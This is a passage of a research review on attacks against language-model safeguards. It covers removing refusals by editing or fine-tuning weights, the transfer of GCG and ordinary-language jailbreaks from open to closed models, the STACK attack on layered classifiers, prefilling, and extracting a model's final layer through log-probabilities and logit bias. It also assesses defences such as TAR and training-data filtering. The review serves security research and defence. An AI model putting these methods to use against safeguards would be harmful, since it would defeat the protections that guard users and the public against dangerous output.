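Someone who can change the weights rarely needs a clever prompt. The large amount of research on GCG is therefore a poor guide to the main danger from open-weight models. A model could resist every known GCG string and still lose its refusals after a $5 edit to its weights. Research on gradient searches like GCG is more relevant to models that an attacker can't alter, if the strings transfer to them. The next section covers transfer.

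The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and treats highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern. The point about incentive seems right, but lack of skill is a weak barrier because, as Young notes, many models edited to remove safeguards can already be downloaded from Hugging Face. A user who can install an ordinary open-weight model can install one of those just as easily.

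### Training models to resist tampering

If users can change the weights, a developer can try to choose weights that are hard to change in harmful ways. The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning run, measures how harmful the attacked model has become and adjusts the original weights to reduce that harm. In symbols, it minimises

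average over simulated attacks *A* of *H*(*A*(*θ*)) + *λR*(*θ*)

where *H* measures the harmfulness of the attacked model, *R* measures damage to ordinary performance and *λ* sets the balance between them. The 2024 paper describes TAR as the first method to hold up under its authors' red-teaming.

TAR did much worse in other researchers' tests. Hossain and colleagues found that it lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but that even before any attack the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the original scored about 0.45. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

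They also built defended models with seven methods, including TAR, and none of the models both withstood the full set of attacks and kept its abilities. The results for a method called Booster depended heavily on the attacker's effort. When the attack used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful, a tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of Booster they tried scored at least 0.82.

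Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got past such defences without any fine-tuning. They tested TAR and SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model's general abilities. Both assume that the attacker will train the model, so the researchers removed a refusal direction instead. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the BeaverTails benchmark:

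| Defence | Harmful answers before the attack | After removing a refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

The success rates in the attack columns are generous, because the team made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version answered it. But an attacker with the weights can also make 96 versions, and ten well-chosen ones recovered 85% of the full success rate on average. TAR held up noticeably better than SEAM here, though how much better is uncertain because the paper gives both 33% and 77% for TAR under the same attack on HarmBench.

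Kuo and colleagues then added refusal-direction removal to the attacks used in training a model, which lowered attack success rates by 10% to 20%. Other researchers report larger gains. Young's review lists a defence that plants decoy directions and cut one attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7% to 18%. But such a defence targets one way of finding the direction, and ARA doesn't involve finding one. Li and colleagues found in cross-tests that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another.

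### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

All of these defences leave the harmful knowledge in the model and try to stop attackers from retrieving it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

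The filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version removed all of them, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a classifier to keep some flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss of ability outside the filtered subject.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out. The models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 training steps, whereas they say outsiders can undo earlier safeguards in several hundred steps or fewer. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly broke a competing defence called circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

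This is the strongest published result among the defences covered here, but its scope is narrower than "tamper-resistant" suggests. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, a small effort for a serious attacker. The benchmark tests knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself, and always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The models tested were also far weaker than current ones, and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed.

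The filtered models still did well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers argue that an attacker who can look up the passage gets little extra from the model. That seems true of simple facts, but less so of help with applying them.

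Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can remove specialised virology and still have a useful general model, but much of the knowledge used in hacking is ordinary programming, which no developer would want to remove.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous an expert could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own methods.

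The team first used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. They rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly 0% while the model kept its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology, using web browsing and expert data, and for cybersecurity, using 264 hacking challenges.

The biology training made a substantial difference. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, then OpenAI's strong closed model, by one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the rest. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same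 as o3, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with browsing.

The training barely helped in cybersecurity. The original model hadn't refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. No version solved any of the simulated networks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of professional-level challenges.

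According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" capability, the company's threshold of concern, in either field. In biology, "High" capability would mean giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

This is a better test than counting the released model's refusals, because it measures what an attacker could get from the model. It still may not have found the most an attacker could get. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what those models could do. They warn that a series of releases could add a lot of risk in total even if each one adds little.

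The study also suggests that filtering out only half of the relevant training data achieves very little. OpenAI had roughly halved the share of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. This doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all the relevant text.

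The reassuring conclusion applies to one model, compared with the models available in mid-2025. Young's study covers newer models, but it measures whether they comply and keep their general abilities. It doesn't measure how dangerous a million dollars of training could make them. Developers may not be testing for this either, since *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers tested rigorously for dangerous capabilities after removing safeguards.

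### Flipping bits in a hosted model

In principle, an attacker could also change the weights of a model that they can't download. A technique called Rowhammer accesses computer memory in a pattern that disturbs neighbouring cells and flips their bits from 0 to 1 or back, which changes a model if those bits store its weights. Earlier attacks of this kind on language models required the victim model's exact weights, its gradients and some of its data. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that needs none of these. The attacker studies a public model with the same architecture, works out which weights matter most and flips the corresponding bits in the victim model.

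That is a much weaker requirement, but a good deal remains. For the attack to work on a real service:

- The attacker must know the architecture and have a public model that shares it.
- The sensitive weights must be in the same places in both models. This is plausible if the victim fine-tuned a public model, and doubtful if it trained its own.
- The attacker must run code on the same physical machine as the victim's model.
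- That machine's memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer despite any error correction.
- The attacker must find out where in memory the chosen weights are stored.
- They must flip exactly those bits, in the number format the victim uses, without crashing the machine.
- The damage must last long enough to be useful, since reloading the model from disk repairs it.

Closed models such as Claude Fable 5.2 don't meet the first condition, because no public model shares their design. The threat model better fits the example Almalky and colleagues give, a hospital that runs a private version of a public model.

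The attacks they describe also differ in purpose from a jailbreak. They sabotage other people's service by degrading the model's answers or forcing it to give a chosen classification. Somebody who wants a version of Llama that doesn't refuse can edit their own copy.

### Stolen weights

If a closed model's weights were stolen, it would be as exposed as a downloadable model. Its only protection would be its trained refusals, which any of the methods above could remove. A stolen "helpful-only" copy, like the one Anthropic used in testing Mythos 5, would have no trained refusals.

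The thief would still need enough hardware to run the model and would have to move a large file unnoticed. Young's copy of Qwen3.8-27B took up 55.6 GB, or about two bytes per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would be about 2 terabytes.

Outsiders can't check how easily a stolen frontier model would lose its refusals. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the best proprietary models. But size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama in TamperBench was no harder to tamper with than the 8-billion one.

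Anthropic's June 2026 judgement about a determined state and Mythos 5 covers theft together with other routes, so it gives no separate probability for theft. It is also a company's view of its own security, and it concerns the strongest kind of attacker, so it is little help in judging the risk from criminals with fewer resources.

If someone steals a model's weights, only protections built into the weights still apply, and the most promising is filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed provider could leave sensitive knowledge out of a model and supply it to trusted users from a separate database. A thief would then have to steal the database as well to get that knowledge.

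## Whether attacks built on open models work on closed ones

An attacker who lacks a closed model's weights can build an attack on a downloadable model and send the finished text to the closed one. Gradient search produces gibberish strings that now rarely work on the closed models researchers have tried, so an attack that succeeds on open weights doesn't always mean that closed services are at risk. Jailbreaks in ordinary language transfer much better, but an attacker can often write those without any weights.

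To build a string that transfers, the attacker usually takes several stand-ins with weights *θ_1*, *θ_2* and so on, and several harmful requests *x_i*. The search looks for one string *s* that minimises the total loss

Σ_m Σ_i *L*(*x_i* + *s*, *θ_m*)

where *L* is the loss defined in the previous section and *x_i* + *s* is a request with the string added. Using many requests and models makes the search less likely to settle on a quirk of one model. The attacker then submits *s* to the target unchanged.

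Published transfer rates use different denominators. Some studies divide by all the harmful requests, while others divide by only the prompts that worked on the open model. Suppose an attack works on the open model for half of all requests, and 60% of those successful prompts also work on the closed model. A study that sends only the successful prompts to the closed model would report a transfer rate of 60%, but the attacker gets answers to only 30% of the original requests.

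### The 2023 transfer rates

Zou and colleagues built two strings on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two Guanaco models. They made a fourth by joining the three together. These are the success rates on 388 new requests:

| Target | Request alone | Best single short string | Any of the four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
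| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets up to four tries per request. For PaLM-2, the team also drew eight answers per try and counted the try as a success if any answer complied. A real attacker could do the same, but every failed try gives the provider another chance to notice.

Zou and colleagues warned against concluding from the low Claude 2 figure that newer models were safer. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5, the model with the highest rate. Claude's chat site also appeared to filter content before it reached the model, while the API did not.

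Longer searches could also make transfer worse. In the run with four stand-ins, success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then fell, apparently because the string had come to fit the stand-ins too closely.

### Replications and provider fixes

Other researchers soon had trouble getting GCG strings to transfer. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that strings built on Vicuna were much less successful on other models, though each search had taken about 12 hours on two GPUs. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the 2023 GCG procedure and tested the strings on 13 open models. They measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful answers over the plain request. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero.

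Meade and colleagues found that attack strings didn't transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2. Some strings failed on the models they were built on, and those built directly on Llama-2-13B raised its attack success rate by only 4 points on average. Zou and colleagues had reported an 84% success rate on new requests for a string built on the 7B version. Meade and colleagues used a more varied set of requests and a different judge, which may account for part of the gap.

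They did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result, because OpenAI could have patched its models or added filters without telling anyone. Zou and colleagues had shown preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their printed examples to stop working. If an attack later fails on a closed model, the provider may therefore have fixed the general weakness or only blocked some known strings.

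Better search methods haven't much changed how well attacks built on open models work on closed ones. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an improved attack string, built on Vicuna-7B, that had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models stayed low. GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to current services because it is old and Vicuna partly copies it.

### Transfer of ordinary-language jailbreaks

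*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a direct comparison of methods on less dated targets. The researchers built prompts on the open model Qwen3-8B and sent the successful ones to two closed reasoning models from 2025:

| Method | How it produces prompts | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search for a string | 2.0% | 2.7% |
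| AutoDAN | Evolutionary search guided by the model's loss | 16.0% | 14.7% |
| PAIR | A second language model revises the prompt | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| ReNeLLM | A language model rewrites the request and embeds it in an ordinary task | 23.3% | 25.3% |
| The paper's own method | Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the model's attention | 64.0% | 71.3% |

PAIR and ReNeLLM need only a model's text output, yet their prompts transferred about ten times as often as GCG's. The paper's own method did best, and it uses internal information: the model's attention, which measures which earlier tokens the model draws on. Access to weights can therefore help even an attacker who doesn't use gradient search. But these rates come from the paper's own test of its new method, on AdvBench, a set of requests from 2023.

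*ICON* (2026) reports even higher rates for conversations in natural language. Prompts that had worked on Claude 4.5 succeeded 95.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4, while those that had worked on GPT-4o succeeded 67.9% of the time on Qwen-max. Claude 4.5 is a closed model, so this attack didn't need access to any model's weights. For a service that returns only text, it belongs with direct attacks made through a chat window.

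Other 2026 results are less favourable to attackers. In *JailBound* (November 2026), prompts built on Qwen2.5-14B transferred to most of the Llama and Qwen models tested at average rates of 24% to 57%. Rates were lowest on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Gemini's fell in between. The most heavily optimised prompts again seemed to fit Qwen2.5-14B too closely.

How well an attack transfers also depends on which open model it was built on. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), prompts that worked on larger open models often worked on smaller ones, but success on a small model didn't carry over well to the largest, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers also replayed 40 successful templates from gpt-oss-120b, word for word, on closed frontier models. A developer that publishes a strong open model may therefore be giving attackers a better model for developing attacks on other models, even if nobody misuses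 the open model directly.

CyberScoop's September 2026 episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* featured Matt Fredrikson, who runs the security company Gray Swan AI. Its summary mentions jailbreaks "found on small open weights models that transferred straight to frontier systems", but gives no models, dates or success rates. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 GCG paper, so the summary may refer to that work. The summary is weak evidence that current systems are vulnerable.

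### Image jailbreaks

Many models also accept pictures, and an attacker with the weights can use gradients to adjust a picture's pixels until it jailbreaks the model. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried this on more than 40 open models. The pictures always worked on the models they were built against, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even when the team built one picture against eight models at once.

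Attacks transferred partially only between nearly identical models. When two models started from identical components and one was trained on some extra data, a picture built on the first raised the second's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. Further training of the same model also weakened the effect. To get strong transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues had to attack eight models closely related to the target together, and even that failed when the target had gone through an additional training stage. Outsiders don't have a similar set of models for Claude or GPT, though the study didn't test closed models.

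*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why only some attacks transfer between models. All language models receive text in roughly the same form, so an attack on the text itself can affect many of them. An attack that shifts a model's internal representations depends on how that model arranges them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues built attacks on the internal representations of text models, which worked on the original model but failed to transfer. Their attacks on the input of vision-language models did transfer.

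These results don't show that image attacks in general fail to transfer. *PHANTOM* (2026) tests a fixed set of image attacks on nine open and six closed models. The attack that worked on the most models largely failed on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while another worked particularly well on those two and less well on the open models. Someone who tested only open models would therefore have focused on the wrong attack for Opus.

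Some altered pictures also make closed models misidentify what the pictures show. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. This is an error of perception, and it doesn't get a model to give a forbidden answer.

### Similarity between the stand-in and the target

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, carried out the broadest test of what governs transfer between text models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. For each model, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in the model's internal representations. If *G* and *G′* are the sets of neighbour links for two models, their similarity is

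|*G* ∩ *G′*| / |*G* ∪ *G′*|

If the models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

A prompt was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the source model and the target model was similar. No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, though prompts also transferred strongly between some dissimilar models.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether distillation increases transfer, as Zou and colleagues had suspected. They trained one open model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, plus some of its own refusals to preserve its safety training. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks transferred better after distillation, including jailbreaks built on the distilled model.

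An attacker could in principle do this to a closed model without sending it a harmful question until the final step. If the answers averaged 300 tokens, 52,000 of them would cost roughly $620 at Fable 5.2's output price. But Angell and colleagues used open models as targets, and none of those in the distillation tests had more than 27 billion parameters. Distilling within a model family hardly changed similarity, which suggests there is a limit to how closely a small stand-in can copy a larger model's representations.

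Sharing a base model has a similar effect, and is a more immediate problem for companies that build private services on public models. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has the public base model but can't query the private fine-tuned version. They built prompts on eight base models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. GCG strings transferred best from a model's own base, but succeeded on only 9% to 40% of requests on average. A new method averaged 63% to 89%. It used the base model's internal representations to choose prompts likely to transfer, and required the attacker to first fine-tune several practice versions of the base model.

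The same study suggests that readable wording alone isn't enough for an attack to transfer. On versions of a DeepSeek model, AutoDAN's more natural prompts transferred 78.6% of the time and GCG's 17.2%. On versions of Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN's transferred only 6.2% of the time and GCG's 24.4%. AutoDAN was also weak when Tan and colleagues ran it directly on the Llama-2 versions, which fits the finding that an attack must work well on its source model in order to transfer.

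The choice of judge can distort all of these rates. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and so substantially overstate how often attacks transfer.

### STACK and layered safeguards

Closed services also run classifiers around the model, and these may stop a prompt that transfers to the model itself. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STACK* on a system they built. Its main model was the open Qwen3-14B, with reasoning switched off. One classifier screened requests and another screened answers. Both were copies of Google's open Gemma 2 model, given written instructions and examples.

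The test set was ClearHarm, a collection of requests for help with causing severe harm. Only answers with the highest harmfulness score counted as successes, and each request got up to 40 rephrasings. An existing persuasion method succeeded on 0% of requests. STACK, which finds a way past each component separately and then combines them, succeeded on 71%. In this version, the attacker had only black-box access but could tell which component had blocked a request.

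In the transfer version of the attack, McKenzie and colleagues built strings against a different pair of classifiers, made from Qwen3, and used them on the Gemma 2 system with a 33% success rate. The longer version of the paper, *STACK* (2025), estimates the computing cost at about $30, compared with $1,000 for the direct attack, excluding earlier trials.

The 33% result doesn't quite show that an attack can work without any interaction with the target system, though the paper presents it as evidence of this. To save time, the researchers chose the best strings by testing them on the target's own classifiers. The stand-in supplied only the strings used against the classifiers, and the attack still sent up to 40 rephrasings of each request to the target. An attacker with no contact with the target would have had to guess which strings to use, and would probably have done worse.

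Unlike a commercial system, this one also had no account bans or log review, and its classifiers were general-purpose models not trained for the job. But the team allowed it to block 15% of harmless requests, far more than most businesses would accept. The transfer attack would also fail against a classifier that reads an answer as the model writes it, because the classifier would see the harmful text before the attacker's string.

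McKenzie and colleagues separately got past the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time, though not with STACK in its published form. Anthropic and OpenAI then patched some of the weaknesses. The exploratory work on Opus 4 involved so many harmful queries that the team's account would have been banned if Anthropic hadn't approved the research. Transfer appeals to attackers partly because they can do most of that work offline. In later direct tests of production safeguards, reported in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not those of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

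Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because an attacker can imitate a model's trained refusals through distillation. STACK shows that classifiers can have the same problem if the attacker has a similar classifier to practise on. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise providers to train their classifiers on private data and not to release them or similar ones. Fable 5's first cyber screen has a further advantage because it reads the model's internal activations, which an outsider's substitute model can't reproduce exactly.

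## Experiments that extract parameters and training data from live services

Some attacks on live services recover some of a model's parameters or passages from its training text. Recovering parameters is much cheaper when a service shows users the probabilities of possible next words and lets them adjust those probabilities, and some providers have restricted these features since 2024. Recovering training data requires only ordinary text answers, so it is possible on far more services.

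### Copying simple models from their confidence scores

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models much simpler than today's chatbots. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML sold online services that sorted a customer's data into categories and returned a confidence value with each answer. In logistic regression, one of the standard methods, the confidence is

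*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

where *x* is a list of *d* input numbers, and *w* and *b* are the hidden parameters. Rearranging gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation, and *d* + 1 queries are usually enough to solve for the *d* + 1 unknowns. Suppose a model has a single input and returns 27% for *x* = 0 and 73% for *x* = 1. The left-hand sides of the two equations are about −1 and 1, so the attacker recovers both of the model's parameters, *b* = −1 and *w* = 2.

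The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on the live services. They copied an Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and a BigML decision tree with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. The copies agreed with the originals on every test input. BigML's minimum charge ran from $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so the BigML attack would have cost between about $0.40 and $20.

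Hiding the confidence values only partly protected the models. Using labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that matched several types of model on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### How a language model's scores reveal its last layer

Nobody can solve for a whole large language model this way, because the model takes words instead of numbers as input and has billions of parameters in many non-linear layers. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can solve for the last layer.

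In its final step, a model turns a hidden vector *g*, a list of *d* numbers that represents the text so far, into one logit for each of the *v* tokens in its vocabulary:

*z* = *Wg*

Here *W* is the final layer, a grid of weights with *v* rows and *d* columns. *d*, called the hidden width, is much smaller than *v*. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096.

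If an attacker sends *n* prompts and puts the resulting logits side by side as columns, the result is

*Q* = *WG*

where the columns of *G* are the hidden vectors for those prompts. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The rank of *Q* can't exceed *d*, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker can therefore keep adding prompts until the rank stops rising, and the number at which it stops is the hidden width.

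Here is a toy model with five tokens and a hidden width of two. Its hidden vectors for three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (1, −3). The attacker sees only the last three columns of the table.

| Token | Hidden weights (row of *W*) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
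| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −4 |

The column for prompt 3 is the column for prompt 2 minus twice the column for prompt 1. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, so the rank stays at two and the attacker learns the width.

The first two columns also contain most of the information in *W*. They equal *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix of the first two hidden vectors, which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker therefore recovers the layer only "up to a linear transformation", which means they can't tell that token A's weights are (1, 0) but can see how the tokens relate to each other. In the logits, row C is the sum of rows A and B, and row D is twice row A minus row B. The same is true of the rows of *W*.

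Real services round their numbers, so no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to it, and looked for a sudden drop. They tested this on six open models with known widths, and for five of them the estimated width was right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

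### The attack on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's API didn't return every logit. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also offered a setting called logit bias, which lets a developer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens in order to favour or ban certain words. Together, these let an attacker work out all the other scores. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the model's usual favourite, *R*. If *y* stands for the log-probabilities that the service returns, then for each of the four tokens

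*z_i* − *z_R* = *y_i* − *y_R* − *B*

The attacker then moves on to the next four tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes about 25,000 queries for each prompt. Finding the width alone takes fewer queries, since it requires scores for only slightly more than *d* tokens.

OpenAI gave the team permission to try the attack on five of its models. These are the results:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
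|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The paper reports a recovered layer only for ada and babbage, although it says at one point that both attacks worked on all five models. The team didn't run the full attack on the other three, to protect those models' weights. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 on average, after allowing for the unknown linear transformation.

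The attack took up to 40 million queries to find the width of a GPT-3.5 model, and recovering the full layer is estimated to take up to 400 million. A customer without OpenAI's permission might have hit rate limits long before finishing.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team warned them. OpenAI's logit bias, for example, no longer affects the returned log-probabilities. Hiding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias required shows how far its score was below the top token's. The best version of this method needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities are visible. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, knew of no method that recovers the full set of scores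 once a provider removes logit bias. The attack therefore depended more on changing the scores than on reading them.

### How far one layer is from a usable copy

The final layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%.

The attacker also lacks every layer that turns a prompt into a hidden vector, so the stolen layer can't produce any text by itself. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and no immediate practical use for the first. The width gives a rough indication of a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The researchers mainly wanted to show that outsiders could extract any precise parameters at all from a commercial model. Distillation is a much better way to get a working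 substitute.

### What else the probabilities reveal

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness but focused more on its uses. Every output of a model lies in the *d*-dimensional space that *W* can produce, and two different models almost never share that space, so it can identify which model produced an output. The researchers tested this on copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, saved at different points in its training. Each output lay only in the space of the copy that produced it.

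A customer could use such a signature to check on a provider. If a model's scores change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has retrained the last layer or switched to another model. The same check could expose a reseller who advertises one model and serves another.

The researchers also tried to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 outputs. The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers settled on 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up. From that width, they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time. Both steps involve a good deal of guesswork, and the public can't check the results against the confirmed figures, which Carlini and colleagues withheld.

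Probabilities can also reveal something about the input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers trained small classifiers on models' 20 highest scores. The classifiers could often predict features of the input that the question hadn't asked about better than chance, and sometimes needed only 100 training examples. This could matter only when the input includes something hidden from the user, such as a developer's system prompt, and predictions that are better than chance may still be far from reliable.

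### Using probabilities to search for jailbreaks

With log-probabilities, an attacker can search for a jailbreak using far fewer queries. Suppose rewording a prompt raises the probability that the answer opens with agreement from 0.01% to 0.02%. An attacker who sees only text would need roughly 100,000 samples of each version to notice. An attacker who sees log-probabilities needs only one query per version, because the log-probability of that opening rises from −9.2 to −8.5.

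In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) built a search on this. They combined a handwritten prompt with a string of 25 random-looking tokens, changed a few of those tokens at a time, and kept a change if it made an agreeable opening more likely. The search could run for up to 10,000 steps and needed no gradients; a list of the 20 most likely tokens was enough. To save time, they often started from a string that had already worked on an easier request.

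They tested 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer the top harmfulness score:

| Model | Handwritten prompt alone | With the search added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0% | 100% |

Log-probabilities accounted for most of the attack's success on GPT-4 Turbo but made no difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, the standard prompt had a success rate of 0% and adding the search barely helped, so rewriting the prompt by hand mattered more.

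Anthropic didn't offer log-probabilities, but this did little to protect its models while attackers could still prefill the answer. The team first reused strings found on GPT-4, which succeeded on all 50 requests with Claude 3 Sonnet but on none with Claude 3 Opus. Prefilling then worked on every request for every Claude model they tried, although the judge made several mistakes on Claude 2.1.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Fable 5.1 rejects prefilled answers, and the success rates don't indicate how well the attack would work against today's safety classifiers.

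### Which services still return log-probabilities

Log-probabilities have become harder to get from the newest models of the three largest US developers. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude models with OpenAI's software, lists log-probabilities and logit bias as settings that Anthropic ignores. The guide covers models up to Fable 5.2.

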